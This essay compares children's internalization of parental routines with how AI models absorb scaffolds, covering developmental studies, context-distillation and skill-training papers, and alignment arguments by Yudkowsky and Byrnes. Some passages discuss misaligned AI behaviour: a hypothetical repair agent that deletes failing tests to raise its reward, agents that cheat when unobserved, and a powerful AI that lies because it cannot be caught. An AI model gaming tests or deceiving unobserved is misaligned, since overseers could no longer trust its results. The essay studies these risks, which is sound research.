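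Observers have to infer this attitude from behavior. *Maternal Psychological Problems During Pregnancy and Child Externalizing Problems* describes one procedure, in which a parent forbids a three-year-old to touch attractive toys and observers classify what the child does every 20 seconds. A child who makes no attempt to touch the toys and needs no prompting counts as committed, and one who needs regular prompting counts as situational. Two further categories cover children who ignore the request and children who protest or whine. The procedure might misclassify a child with no interest in the toys as committed.

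Kochanska and colleagues followed 108 children through their first four years. Mothers asked them to keep at a tedious task (a "do" demand) or to leave something attractive alone (a "don't" demand), and the researchers later watched whether the children kept their mothers' rules when by themselves. Committed compliance was linked to rule-keeping and situational compliance was not, even after the researchers accounted for how forcefully the mothers used their authority. Similarly, in Kochanska and Aksan's *A Longitudinal Study of the Roots of Preschoolers' Conscience*, committed compliance in toddlers predicted internalization at preschool age, and situational compliance did not.

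This is the best evidence here that acceptance helps children internalize rules. If it does, the analogy with a model that accepts nothing is weaker. But the link is a correlation, and an easygoing temperament could make a child both eager to comply and well behaved when alone. In *Committed compliance, moral self, and internalization*, Kochanska tested a possible mechanism with 74 children, asking whether committed compliance shapes how children see themselves morally and whether that view then guides their conduct. The data supported this mechanism only for boys, and only for demands not to do something.

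The links in the 2001 study were also specific to the kind of demand. A child's eagerness to leave forbidden toys alone was related to how well she followed that kind of rule, and much less clearly to whether she would keep tidying. This is some evidence against the idea that a child who takes over one routine becomes more orderly in general.

Good behavior when alone doesn't prove acceptance either. *Adultcentrism in the moral instruction of Di Zi Gui*, which discusses a classic Chinese text for children, uses a distinction from self-determination theory, a psychological theory of motivation. A child may obey to avoid punishment, to avoid shame or guilt, or because she understands the reason for a rule. When alone, the child who would feel guilty might keep the rule as reliably as the child who understands it. Both have internalized the rule in the thin sense, but only the child who understands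 it would be likely to notice when the reason for it no longer applies.

Refusal is an ordinary part of childhood. *Mothers’ Insistence when Prohibiting Infants from Harming Others in Everyday Interactions* reports that infants complied at once with 59% of prohibitions on harming others, 42% of those about their own safety, and 46% of those about practical matters. In some of the remaining cases, the infant may not have been paying attention. Leijten and colleagues point out that some resistance reflects a child's growing autonomy. Refusal can also change the support itself. If a daughter refuses to carry the water bottle, her father may explain what it is for or cross it off the list.

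However, parents can often overcome a refusal. Leijten and colleagues combined 19 experiments, nearly all lasting a single session. Putting a child in time-out for disobeying raised observed compliance by 1.72 standard deviations, and briefly ignoring the child raised it by 0.36. Praise had no reliable effect. These experiments measured obedience, so they can't show whether the children kept the rule later. Obedience under pressure may be the situational kind that Kochanska and colleagues found unrelated to rule-keeping.

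### Adults choose most of the supports

These four acts are easy to overstate. The girl didn't choose her school, the day of her swimming lesson, or the items on her list, and she probably wouldn't have thought to have one. Even a child who complies willingly is following someone else's plan. In the experiments, too, adults picked the toys, the demonstrations and the rules.

This last point partly reflects how laboratories work. *Curiosity‐based learning in infants* (Twomey and Westermann, 2017) notes that in most studies of early development the experimenter fixes what infants see and for how long, whereas elsewhere infants explore largely in their own order. The experiments may therefore understate how much infants select. But adults also arrange the home, locking some cupboards and putting some books on low shelves. It may be that adults decide most of which supports a child encounters,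 and the child influences which of them he or she absorbs.

### Is the choosing outsourced?

Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) argue in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* that children flexibly choose what to attend to, what to learn, and when to act or watch. In AI development, by contrast, engineers collect and filter the data, decide the order of the training stages and design the rewards. Once deployed, models learn essentially nothing. The paper describes AI learning as "outsourced" to human experts.

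Dupoux and colleagues propose a system that learns both by observing and by acting, with a controller that switches between the two. The controller would use signals such as prediction error and uncertainty to determine which data the system learns from and when it explores. They want the controller's rules to be hardwired, as if evolution had fixed them. They admit that this may seem extreme, because people acquire learning strategies from their culture, but argue that a fixed controller could still support such learning.

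So the component meant to make the learner autonomous follows rules that the learner did not choose and cannot revise. Infants are in much the same position, since the infants watching the boxes presumably did not decide to prefer 1.25 bits. A critic of AI training therefore can't object only that the standard for selecting data came from outside the model, and has to identify something else that the child does and the model doesn't.

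The claim that deployed models learn nothing also needs qualifying. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a method by which a model improves from records of its own use, without a reward or human labels. The researchers tested it on Frozen Lake and Sokoban, the two text games from the earlier work on context distillation. The model plays, writes notes on what it has learned about the rules and good strategies, and then absorbs the notes by context distillation. The improved model then repeats the cycle. This time the researchers used whatever notes the model had written after a preset number of games, rather than picking out the best ones.

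On Sokoban, a small model won 7.5% of games at first. Training with the raw records of its games as the teacher's context raised this only to 7.8%, but training with the model's notes raised it to 21.4%. The improvement depended largely on what the model extracted from its experience. On Frozen Lake, an even smaller model went from 7.3% to 31.1% with notes from its own games and to 22.7% with notes from a larger model's games. Dong and colleagues suggest that the larger model's notes may contain strategies that the smaller one can't carry out.

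Even so, researchers made most of the decisions. They prompted the model to write general rules and winning strategies. They also chose the games, how many to play before each round of training, and how long each round lasted. The model selected what to write in its notes but could not reject them before training. Dupoux and colleagues are thus wrong if they mean that no current method lets a model learn from its own experience in use, but mostly right about who decides what training is for.

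### A model selects for another model

In SkillCore, the method of Liu and colleagues, the student has no part in the selection. A skill is a package of instructions, scripts and other resources that an agent can load when a task calls for it. Liu and colleagues began with 3.35 million records of real agents at work. An agent successfully loaded a skill and then did something further in only 3.2% of them. From these runs, they chose 44,960 that covered a wide range of skills and inspected them more closely.

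Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then scored each run from 1 to 5 for quality and each skill from 1 to 5 for how widely its procedure would apply. A skill qualified for removal only if both scores were at least 4, the agent had followed the skill, and the run had no repeated error loops or user complaints. Claude marked the text connected with the skill for deletion, or rewrote the passage if the skill and the work could not be separated. It then checked each edited run on six points, including whether the agent's useful actions were still there. After these checks, 10,037 runs remained, and a length limit removed some of those.

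Liu and colleagues fine-tuned two models, with 8 billion and 72 billion weights, on the edited runs. As a control, they trained the same models on the same runs with the skill text left in. They also tried SkillCore's default version, which adds one unedited skill-using run for every four edited ones.

Each of the 348 tasks in the main test began from a recorded run, just before the agent loaded a general skill. The models had to continue without the skill's text. Claude Opus 4.8 compared each continuation with the original model's and scored both from 1 to 5. A separate test used 228 tasks in which the agent did need a skill, for example because the skill contained private information, and recorded whether the model tried to load one.

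| Model and training | Tried to load the withheld general skill | Preferred to the original model | Change in judged quality | Tried to load a needed skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, original | 16.7% | – | – | 50.0% |
| 8B, skill text kept | 44.5% | 58.9% | +16.4% | – |
| 8B, skill text removed | 2.6% | 82.8% | +54.4% | 13.2% |
| 8B, default mixture | 19.5% | 75.9% | +42.8% | 52.6% |
| 72B, original | 33.6% | – | – | 65.4% |
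| 72B, skill text kept | 59.5% | 35.1% | −11.7% | – |
| 72B, skill text removed | 0.9% | 62.4% | +16.0% | 7.0% |
| 72B, default mixture | 30.2% | 54.9% | +7.3% | 65.8% |

The control matters because fine-tuning on good runs might help even with the skills left in. Keeping the skill text made both models rely on skills more, while removing it nearly eliminated attempts to load skills and produced better work. But the test may exaggerate the difference in quality, because each model had at most three turns and trying to load an unavailable skill would presumably waste one.

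SkillCore's headline improvements are 54.4% for the 8B model and 24.8% for the 72B model, both trained only on edited runs. The 72B result used twice as much data; with the original amount, the gain was 16.0%. The default mixture improved the two models by 42.8% and 7.3%. These percentages are relative to a low starting score, so the 8B model's 54.4% is a rise of 1.23 points, from roughly 2.3 to 3.5 out of 5.

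Improvement extended to skills missing from the training data. On tasks involving 120 such skills, the judge preferred the 8B model trained on edited runs 82.2% of the time, almost the same as its overall rate. The gains also did not grow steadily with the number of training runs that used a skill. One explanation is that different skills share procedures. Another is that the model mainly learned to carry out a task competently instead of looking for instructions. If so, the improvement would be real, but "internalizing skills" would be a misleading description of it.

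### Losing the habit of asking

Training only on edited runs also made the models much less likely to load skills that they still needed. The rate fell from 50.0% to 13.2% for the 8B model and from 65.4% to 7.0% for the 72B model. When they did load a skill, they nearly always chose the right one, so the problem was mainly that they failed to load one at all. The infants with the hidden toys did nearly the reverse, asking more often when they had no way of knowing the answer.

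The training data explains the loss. In every edited run, the agent went ahead without the skill and did the work well. The runs shown to the student left out the original agent's reading of the instructions, so they did not distinguish tasks the agent could do unaided from tasks it had needed help with.

Adding skill-using runs restored the rate to 52.6% and 65.8%, but also restored attempts to load the general skills. Both originally and with the default mixture, the 8B model loaded needed skills 33 points more often than it tried to load withheld general ones. For the 72B model, the gap grew from 32 points to 36. The two tests differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the mixture mostly changed how readily the models tried to load skills and did little to improve how well they chose when to do so. The 8B model still produced clearly better work than before.

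These results are preliminary. Liu and colleagues trained each model with one random seed, generated one answer per task and collected one judgment per answer, so they can't say how much the figures would vary. The tasks replayed recorded tool results instead of running the models' commands, so a wrong command might have received a sensible reply. The judge, Claude, was the same model that had selected and edited the training runs. A student trained on work that Claude rates highly may score well partly because it has picked up the qualities Claude favors. Human judges or real task results would be a better check.

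### Keeping what worked

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SIRI*, give the agent's own results a larger role. The agent first practices by reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely if they lead to a high return, the total reward for a run. It then writes short skills based on its own successful runs. To find out whether these skills help, the method runs the agent on the same task both with and without them and calculates

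Δ = average return with skills − average return without skills

The method keeps a skill in use if its running average of Δ is high enough and retires it if the average stays negative. In the final phase, the agent learns to take the skill-guided actions without seeing the skills, but only from runs on tasks where Δ was above zero. The loss also gives more weight to actions that led to better results than the alternatives. It excludes the agent's written reasoning, so the skills reach the agent's weights only through the actions.

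Suppose the agent succeeds in three of four attempts at a task with a skill, and in two of four without it. Then Δ is 0.25 and the skill-guided runs pass the gate. With so few attempts, luck matters a lot. If the skill were useless and the agent succeeded half the time either way, Δ would be positive in about 36% of such comparisons. The running average helps filter out useless skills over many tasks.

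In a simulated online shop, He and colleagues' agent succeeded on 81.3% of tasks without skills, against 72.8% for ordinary reinforcement learning. On household tasks in a text world, the rates were 93.0% and 90.8%. Before the final phase, the shopping agent had succeeded on 80.5% of tasks with its skills and 71.9% without them, so it ended up slightly better without skills than it had been with them. Since ordinary reinforcement learning continued during that phase, some of the gain may have come from practice. When a stronger model, Gemini 3 Flash, wrote the skills, the agent improved faster at first, but the final results were similar.

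### Whether the filter is a choice

SIRI's gate resembles an infant's attention in one respect, which is that what the agent learns from depends on its own record, just as what held an infant's gaze depended on what she had already seen. The designers of the shopping task defined success, but the infants didn't set their own standard either, so it would be inconsistent to call only one of these processes selection.

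However, the gate has no counterpart to refusal. If the company trained its repair agent this way and defined the return as the share of tests that pass, the agent might delete a failing test during a successful run and turn this into a skill. Runs with the skill would earn higher returns, so they would pass the gate, and training would make the behavior part of the model. A friend could also teach the girl a bad trick that works, but she might refuse to use it because she cares about something else, such as not lying to her father. Such a refusal requires a second standard that can override success, and the gate's only standard is the return.

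Who selects the training runs hardly matters for the modest conclusion that a trained model will do a kind of task reliably without its scaffold. SkillCore's students chose none of their runs and still improved. Consistency across different tasks depends more on the standard used for selection. If the rewards for software repair and contract review favor different habits, selecting runs by their results could make the agent less consistent between the two.

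This affects the argument about aims most. If a designer's filter determines which behavior survives, the surviving behavior is better evidence of what the filter rewards than of what the model would pursue under a different reward. The model may still have aims of its own, and researchers could look for them by letting a trained model review the skills proposed for its next round of training and reject any of them. Some of these skills would raise the return by dishonest means. If the model consistently rejected those, however they were worded, and also avoided the same tricks in its work, it would be doing something close to refusing. Its standard would probably have come from earlier training, but the girl also got much of hers from her parents.

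## Innate drives and what stands in for them

The girl learned many of her refusals from her parents, but nobody taught her to get hungry, to poke at unfamiliar things, or to like her father's smile. These are drives, built-in motivations that did not come from a scaffold. A drive could serve three purposes when a child takes over a routine, and coherence depends on each in a different way.

A drive could give a learner goals, as hunger gives a child a reason to pack lunch. Without goals, a learner can't be coherent, because there is nothing for its behavior to fit. But goals alone don't make a learner coherent. A newborn has urgent drives and wants milk, then sleep, then company, with little to connect these wants.

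A drive could also lead children to explore. Infants choose what to look at without being asked, and older children try things nobody has shown them. Exploring helps a child extend a routine, perhaps from packing a school bag to packing a suitcase. But it doesn't keep her working toward one aim, and it may well distract her from packing.

Finally, a drive could make a child care about other people's approval. A father's smile can strengthen a habit only if his daughter likes the smile. If she also enjoys imagining it, she has a reason to pack properly while he is at work. The drive for approval is therefore the best candidate to explain why a child keeps up a habit when nobody is watching.

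### The Detached Lever Fallacy

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, argued that raising an AI like a child would not make it turn out like one. He retold the plot of an old television show. A crew captures an alien ship that can pass straight through asteroids, and the captain pries a lever off its bridge and carries it home. In the show, his own ship can then pass through asteroids too. The Detached Lever Fallacy is the belief that the lever was doing the work. Yudkowsky's argument runs roughly as follows:

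1. Upbringing works on a child because inherited machinery responds to it.
2. A conditional response needs more machinery than an unconditional one.
3. An AI lacks the human machinery unless something puts it there.
4. So the same upbringing need not have the same effect on an AI.

For premise 1, he gives the example of trying to raise a fish as a Mormon. For premise 2, he compares an animal that always has thick fur with one that grows it in cold weather. The second needs everything the first has, plus a way to sense cold and a connection from that sense to the fur. People overlook such machinery because it is always there. Parents visibly differ in how kind they are, while nearly every child can respond to kindness, so people give all the credit to the parents' kindness.

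Yudkowsky concludes that it would be easier to build an AI that is simply kind than one that becomes kind if its parents are loving and occasionally strict. That may be true of a program written from scratch, but a language model already responds to almost anything in its prompt. The repair agent, for example, runs its tests more often when its prompt includes a checklist that calls for them. Getting it to run them without the checklist takes extra training, such as context distillation. Yudkowsky could fairly reply that the conditional response still needs more machinery, which earlier training has already built.

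### The creole example

Yudkowsky cited creoles as evidence that children do more than mimic what they hear. Creoles are languages that arose within a few generations among people who had no common language, often on colonial plantations. He says that children who grow up hearing a jumble of pseudo-languages end up speaking a true language with a grammar. The jumble is usually thought to be a pidgin, a makeshift code with few words and little structure that adults use to communicate.

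A 2025 UC Irvine lecture, *Biological bases of language acquisition I*, still presents this account, listing pidgins and creoles as evidence that people without a language to learn from will create one. But in *Uniformitarianism in Language Speciation* (2026), Mufwene and Aboh reject the idea that creoles need a special explanation. They argue that creoles formed through the same kinds of contact and gradual restructuring that turned Latin into the Romance languages.

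The best-known evidence for this side is a 2017 comparison of 48 creoles with 111 other languages. The creoles had a recognizable profile, but the researchers attributed it mainly to shared ancestry, since most of them descend from Western European and West African languages. Martin Haspelmath, one of the researchers, says in the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History's *Humans Learn Complex Grammatical Patterns Even in Extremely Challenging Circumstances* that there is no evidence these languages went through a pidgin stage.

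Other linguists dispute that comparison. In UT Austin's *How Creole Languages Evolve May Depend on How People Began Using Them* (2020), Sessarego objects that it left out the features most likely to disappear when a creole forms. Bakker (2026), in *Neo-uniformitarianism and creole languages*, sees major flaws in it and argues that special historical events, namely forced displacement and forced labor among people who spoke many languages, produced a special type of language. His explanation doesn't credit children with the result.

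Children's role is also in doubt. In *Children are not the main agents of language change*, Raviv, Blasi and Kempe (2025) accept that children's imperfect learning produces forms they never heard, but conclude that children are not the main source of lasting change. In *Young children do not change language* (Kempe, Blasi and Raviv, 2026), they add that many of young children's innovations count as mistakes and do not spread through the community, and that young children are poorly equipped to bring structure into a new system. Blasi also worked on the 2017 comparison, so the three papers are not independent.

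Yudkowsky would do better with another case from the Irvine lecture, Nicaraguan Sign Language, which deaf children developed with no established sign language to copy. However, Kempe and colleagues' conclusion about new languages would count against crediting the youngest of those children. Premise 1 doesn't depend on either case, because even copying a grammar faithfully takes a brain that can do it. The more interesting suggestion, that children turn disorder around them into order, becomes doubtful, because if creole grammars mostly came from older grammars, the structure was largely there to absorb.

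### Hanson's reply

The economist Robin Hanson agreed in the comments that treating an AI like a human child would not suffice. He asked whether Yudkowsky would also agree that how a "grown" AI turned out would depend on the environment people had "raised" it in. Yudkowsky agreed, but added that the environment's effect would depend on how the programmers had made the young AI respond to it.

The two disagree less than the tone of their exchange suggests. Both accept that environment matters, and the open question is how a particular kind of AI responds to a particular environment. Yudkowsky, however, pictured programmers writing that response line by line. Engineers don't write code that tells a language model how to treat a checklist. They choose a network, a loss and a large body of text, and they test the model to find out how it responds. So the fact that nobody programmed the human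 response no longer shows that a model lacks it. The model could have learned it from the text, because people with human drives wrote that text.

### The reward function in the child's head

Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain's motivations for the sake of AI safety, thinks people acquire their goals through reinforcement learning over a lifetime. In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, he argues that the reward function, the rule that determines what counts as rewarding, is in the child's brain. Parents affect what the rule responds to, but they can't change the rule itself.

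Byrnes illustrates this with a child who enjoys defiant thoughts. The child feels the enjoyment at the exact moment of each thought, perhaps 3,000 times a day. Parents give praise a few times a day, sometimes after misbehavior they didn't see, and the child may find it embarrassing. These figures are only illustrative, but they show why even a devoted father provides little of the child's reward, and his praise may not work as a reward.

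Byrnes also argues that people keep learning in this way as adults, rather than learning patterns in childhood and getting stuck with them. As he recalls the research on heritability, parenting style has some effect on children's behavior, but the effect fades when they grow up. He also points out that American opinion on gay marriage changed within a lifetime, and that people can act quite differently with family and with friends. He allows exceptions, such as regional accents and some phobias. One reader objected that early experience could still matter a great deal by determining which rewards a person ever comes across.

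If Byrnes is right, a routine lasts only while something in the learner's own reward function favors it. The girl might still pack carefully at twenty, but she would do it because she hates being without lunch, and hardly at all because her father once put up a list. That would weaken the coherence argument as it applies to humans, which assumes that supports have a lasting effect.

If a model's weights stay fixed after training, its habit of running tests needs no further reward, because only more training could weaken it. So a child may need a drive to keep up a routine that such a model would keep without one.

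### Approval as the glue of long plans

In *Social drives 2*, Byrnes describes Approval Reward, which makes people feel good when someone they like or admire feels good about them, and bad when that person disapproves. He proposes that imagining the other person's reaction also triggers a faint version of the reward, and guesses that people might imagine such reactions 10,000 times a day. He identifies the resulting feeling as pride. The imagined reward would explain why people follow norms when nobody could find out.

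Byrnes makes the connection to coherence in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*. An eighteen-year-old decides to become a doctor and signs up for a chemistry class. In standard reinforcement learning, a discount factor γ, a number below 1, shrinks a reward for each step of delay. With daily steps and γ = 0.99, a reward 15 years away keeps

0.99^5475 ≈ 10⁻²⁴

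of its value, which is practically nothing. To keep half its value, γ would have to be about 0.99987. Byrnes thinks the calculation is beside the point anyway, since she has never been a doctor and so has never received the reward. Something has to make the chemistry class appealing now, and he thinks that it is almost always pride in being the kind of person who is on the way to becoming a doctor.

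This is the strongest argument here that human coherence depends on approval, but it relies on everyday experience and a proposed brain mechanism. Byrnes acknowledges that scientists have not yet identified some of the neurons the mechanism requires. People may also have other immediate reasons to take a chemistry class, such as liking chemistry.

The theory also implies that the approval drive makes a person's conduct more consistent, but around whatever her friends and idols admire, so her conduct can change when her friends do. Byrnes imagines someone who likes both reading in bed and walking alone. Among friends who admire walkers, she will see walking as what she truly wants and reading as a bad habit, and among bookish friends she will see them the other way around.

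An agent without a drive for approval might hold its goals more firmly. Byrnes argues that an agent that wants a cure for cancer has a reason to keep wanting one until it succeeds. He worries about such agents because he expects them to be ruthless. His account therefore uses approval to explain how humans can be fairly coherent, and often decent, but it doesn't show that every coherent agent needs that drive.

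### How much of the machinery is special

In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, the psychologist Heyes (2023) thinks children can start following norms with far fewer specialized mechanisms than many theorists suppose. She criticizes the view that humans inherit mechanisms specifically for detecting social rules, storing them and wanting to obey them. On her account, a toddler learns to give because giving gets her a hug, just as she learns to reach because reaching gets her a toy. She can also learn by watching another child get a hug for giving something, a kind of learning that rats and birds share.

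Heyes also explains how a child could come to comply for its own sake. Suppose a Victorian child stands up whenever an adult enters the room, and the adults smile. After the feeling of standing up has been paired with smiles many times, the feeling itself becomes rewarding in that setting. The child then no longer needs to get a smile or even expect one. Standing may instead become a reflex. Either would count as internalization in the thin sense, without a rule in the child's head.

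Rules come later, in middle childhood, when children increasingly represent what others expect. Heyes argues that they learn to do this from other people, largely through talk. They learn to interpret a vague bad feeling as guilt or shame, which makes them less reliant on other people's enforcement to comply. Among 10- to 15-year-olds, for example, the quality of conversations with parents and peers about moral questions predicts how their moral reasoning develops.

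Some of Heyes's evidence comes from brain studies. When adults hear that others share their opinion of a face or a piece of music, their brains respond in the same reward areas as when they receive food or money. That fits general-purpose learning, but it would also fit a special norm system that used those areas. Heyes proposes a sharper test in which children are rewarded for copying careless adults or members of other groups. This should be easy to teach if children rely on general learning, but hard if they inherit an urge to follow their own group. She presents her theory as a framework for such experiments and does not claim to have settled the matter.

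Heyes and Byrnes both rely mainly on general learning and both include an inherited ingredient, so their disagreement is narrower than nature versus nurture. Heyes grants that evolution made people more attentive to faces and voices and more sensitive to social rewards. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* likewise treats approval as a form of reinforcement that has spread norms since early in human history. Heyes and Byrnes disagree about the source of pride and guilt, which Byrnes traces to an innate response to imagined approval and Heyes to how children learn to interpret their feelings.

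That disagreement matters for machines. If Heyes is right, any learner that finds some signal rewarding might come to follow norms for their own sake, with that signal replacing the smile. But Byrnes thinks that if someone secretly pressed a reward button whenever a robot followed the rules, the robot would come to want people to notice it following them, which would give it a reason to cheat when nobody is looking.

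### What a language model has instead

A language model brings habits from the text it learned from, and developers then shape those habits with rewards they choose. A parent has to work with a child's reward function without being able to edit it. Developers have that control but may not know which rewards to choose. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes training signals as far less explored than network designs or learning rules, and suggests that evolution built many specific signals into the brain.

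Within a task, a prompt and a reward work well as substitutes for innate drives in setting goals. The repair agent's prompt specifies what to fix, and training can reward the fix. The SIRI agent improved at shopping and household tasks without hunger or ambition, guided only by its designers' definition of success. Finding out what it would pursue if the prompt and the reward conflicted would require tests of stable preferences.

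Exploration once looked like the clearest gap between children and AI models. In 2023 the psychologists Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Alison Gopnik argued that language models were powerful imitators but poor innovators. One of their tests asked how to draw a circle without a compass. The useful choice was a round-bottomed teapot, though people associate a ruler more closely with drawing. Children did well on problems like this, and the models of the time did worse. The researchers also doubted that models could discover new cause-and-effect relations the way children do, by experimenting.

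Models have moved well past that description, which was fair in 2023. The ARC-AGI-3 games require this kind of discovery, and by November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra had a perfect score on them with the adapted setup. Frieder's agents played the games much like experimenters, so a learner evidently doesn't need an infant's curiosity to explore well.

A model may still need a reason to start exploring. Someone asked these agents to win a game, whereas a baby stares at a box without being asked. A model can also easily lose the habit of looking for information. Training SkillCore's student models only on runs without skill text made them far less likely to load skills they still needed. The drop would probably have been smaller if the models had a drive to find things out that didn't depend on those examples. So models can now explore, but whether they do seems to depend heavily on their prompts and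 recent training.

There is much less evidence on approval. Byrnes observes that language models behave to some extent as if they had Approval Reward, and he thinks this is because they imitate people who do have it. Pessimists reply that this behavior is fake or brittle and will break down in more capable models. Byrnes says he doesn't know who is right about language models. For agents that learn mainly by reinforcement, he is confident that the drive will be missing unless programmers deliberately include it, and he thinks nobody yet knows how to do that.

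Heyes doesn't apply her theory to language models, but it suggests reasons for both hope and caution. She thinks children learn part of norm-following through talk, and that is the part a model is most likely to find in text, which is full of people telling each other what they ought to do. But in children this talk builds on years of rewarded giving and sharing, while a language model gets the talk first. Heyes also notes that much of what people say about right and wrong is an after-the-fact explanation of something they did out of habit. A model could therefore learn to discuss norms fluently while still acting in whatever ways its rewards had favored.

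Byrnes worries about a related problem in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*. When he is tempted to lie, he pictures getting caught and feeling ashamed. An AI far more powerful than the people around it might have no realistic chance of getting caught, and an imitation of human shame might then stop restraining it. But he also points out that people can care how they would look to a cartoon character, who will never catch them. He has long been undecided, and an experiment would be more informative than either intuition. Researchers could train a model to follow a norm, tell it convincingly that nobody will check its work, and compare its behavior with that of a model told that its work will be reviewed.

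### Which conclusions need a drive

The modest conclusion that a trained model will reliably do a kind of task without its scaffold doesn't depend on innate drives. Student models trained by context distillation kept much or all of the benefit of their prompts after the prompts were removed, without first being given a desire for approval. Byrnes's and Yudkowsky's arguments don't undermine this result, because it rests on measurements of models rather than on how children grow up.

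Consistent conduct across different tasks requires an influence that applies to all of them. Pride could be that influence for the girl, who may want to be a careful person whether she is packing a bag or feeding a neighbor's cat. Outside supports seem to affect a narrower range of conduct. Heyes reports that people who have lived with institutions that punish selfishness give more in economic games, but are no more likely to punish others who fail to give. For a model, this influence might come from human text or from rewards that favor the same conduct in every kind of work. Either could replace a drive, but a checklist for software repair can't be expected to do so by itself.

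The child's drives matter most for stable aims. The girl had her aims before the list went up, so her steadiness afterward isn't evidence that lists create aims. A model could acquire lasting aims from its training, and these might serve the same function as an inherited drive. But they would come from the training text and rewards, so anyone who wanted to predict them would have to study those rather than the scaffold, since the girl didn't get her aims by absorbing a scaffold.

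## Years of development and steps of training

The girl with the school bag needed most of a school year to take over her list, while a small model learned a page of notes about a game in 50 training steps. Whether both learned gradually depends on what "gradually" means. Learning is slow if it takes a long time by the calendar. It is incremental if it consists of many small changes. It is staged if a helper withdraws support in steps as the learner needs it less, which is known as fading.

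Gradient training is always incremental, because each update shifts the weights only slightly. Developers can also divide it into stages, but they rarely make it slow. *PATS* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports a training run that took about 22 and a half hours. For each of the 150 updates, the agent attempted 16 household tasks eight times each, making 19,200 attempts in all. A child who packs a bag on 190 school mornings a year would need about a century to get as much practice as the agent got in less than a day.

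### The child's timetable

The muttering at the door is private speech. *Inner Speech*, a 2015 review, describes it as almost universal among young children. Jean Piaget, the psychologist who first described it in the 1920s, thought it showed that young children can't yet adapt what they say to a listener. Vygotsky saw it as a step toward inner speech and predicted that it would peak in the preschool years and then decline.

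Observers have mostly recorded private speech in children aged about two to seven. According to *Private speech*, which compares children with a large language model, research supports the broad pattern, in which audible self-talk gives way to quieter forms by about seven or eight. There is little support for fixed ages, however. *Reconsidering intrapersonal communication through an interdisciplinary lens* mentions a study of five- to seven-year-olds doing three tasks. The frequency of self-directed speech varied with age on only one, a test of selective attention.

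A small preschool study, *A proposal for monitoring the process of internalization following Galperin's conception*, suggests how fast this change can happen. Its average measure of speech addressed to other people was 18.9 in the first preschool grade, 6.4 in the second and 1.5 in the third. By the third grade, the most common form was speech that observers could not hear. The study compared 86 children in different grades rather than following the same children as they grew, so some of the difference may come from other differences between the groups.

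*Private speech* also describes a much faster version of this pattern. People of any age tend to talk to themselves when they start a hard task and go quiet as they get better at it. An adult assembling a flat-pack wardrobe might go through this cycle in an afternoon. So even in humans, some of what looks like years of development may be practice at a particular task.

Self-control takes longer to develop. Psychologists use the term executive function for the abilities to hold back an impulse, keep information in mind, switch between tasks and plan. *A canonical trajectory of executive function maturation from adolescence to adulthood* (Tervo-Clemmens, Calabro and colleagues, 2023) combined four American datasets covering 10,766 people aged 8 to 35. Participants made repeated visits in two of the datasets (196 and 831 people) and were tested once in the other two (588 and 9,151 people). Together,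 the datasets included 23 measures from 17 tasks, such as naming the ink color of a word that spells a different color.

Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues fitted flexible curves, whereas many earlier studies had assumed a particular shape of growth, such as a straight line. They then estimated the slope at every tenth of a year. Twenty of the 23 measures changed reliably with age, and those 20 followed much the same curve. Accuracy rose by about 0.14 standard deviations a year between ages 10 and 15, more slowly from 15 to 18, and by only about 0.02 standard deviations a year between 18 and 20. After that, the curve was flat. On average, at least 95% of the change between ages 8 and 35 came before 18.

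People also improve by taking the same test again, which could be mistaken for development. The researchers adjusted for this in the datasets with repeated visits, and found the same curve in those where each person visited only once. However, the tasks were emotionally neutral, and a teenager who does well on them might still be impulsive among friends. Executive function is also different from coherence, so showing that choices become more consistent with age requires separate evidence.

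### What the years add

The abilities also grew together. A combined score from other kinds of task accounted for about 79% of the age-related change in accuracy on any given measure, and about 71% of the change in speed. So a child who gets better at holding back impulses will usually get better at planning too.

This creates a problem for the argument about coherence. Suppose the girl is much steadier at fifteen than she was at seven, in nearly everything she does. She may have internalized her father's lists, but her general self-control has also grown, which would make her steadier even at things nobody gave her a list for. Some of the coherence that the argument attributes to children taking over supports may therefore come from growing up. Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues didn't measure how much help each child received, so their data can't be used to separate the two effects.

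Several things change at once as children grow up. In *Developmental Changes in the Structure of Executive Function from Early To Late Adolescence* (2025), Ma, Liu and colleagues note that the gains of adolescence coincide with synaptic pruning, in which the brain removes connections between cells, and myelination, which insulates nerve fibers. They also coincide with new schools and changes in family and social life. Ma and colleagues offer one reason to think that supports matter. Compared with children in Western countries, Chinese children hear more instructions such as "pay attention" from parents and teachers, and they tend to score higher on tests of inhibition and attention. That fits the idea that children internalize such instructions, but the countries differ in many other ways.

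A model has no obvious counterpart to brain maturation while it trains, because engineers fix the size and layout of its network beforehand. The closest thing may be the release of a larger model, but that replaces the earlier model rather than developing it.

Over the years, the girl also packs her bag in different situations. She does it when she is late, has a cold or is staying with her grandmother, and at eleven she changes schools and needs different things.

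Years of development also give other people time to notice mistakes. Suppose a child has learned to pack "correctly" by putting everything she owns into her bag every day. The bag passes any check against the list. Then one morning her father happens to lift it and talks to her about how heavy it is. Nobody planned this check, and it happened only because the habit lasted long enough for someone to notice it. The instructions that Ma and colleagues describe are the closest thing here to evidence about such corrections, so the importance of the corrections is an inference.

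### Fading for agents

Developers usually fade an agent's scaffold during reinforcement learning. In a common method called GRPO, the agent attempts the same task several times. Training then makes an attempt more likely if it did better than the group's average, and less likely if it did worse. If every attempt fails, there is no better attempt to favor and the agent learns nothing from the task. For an agent that succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that eight attempts include at least one success and one failure is

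1 − *p*⁸ − (1 − *p*)⁸

This is about 15% if *p* is 0.02 and about 94% if *p* is 0.3. A skill file that raises the success rate from 2% to 30% would therefore make the task useful for training about six times as often, even if the developers plan to remove the file later.

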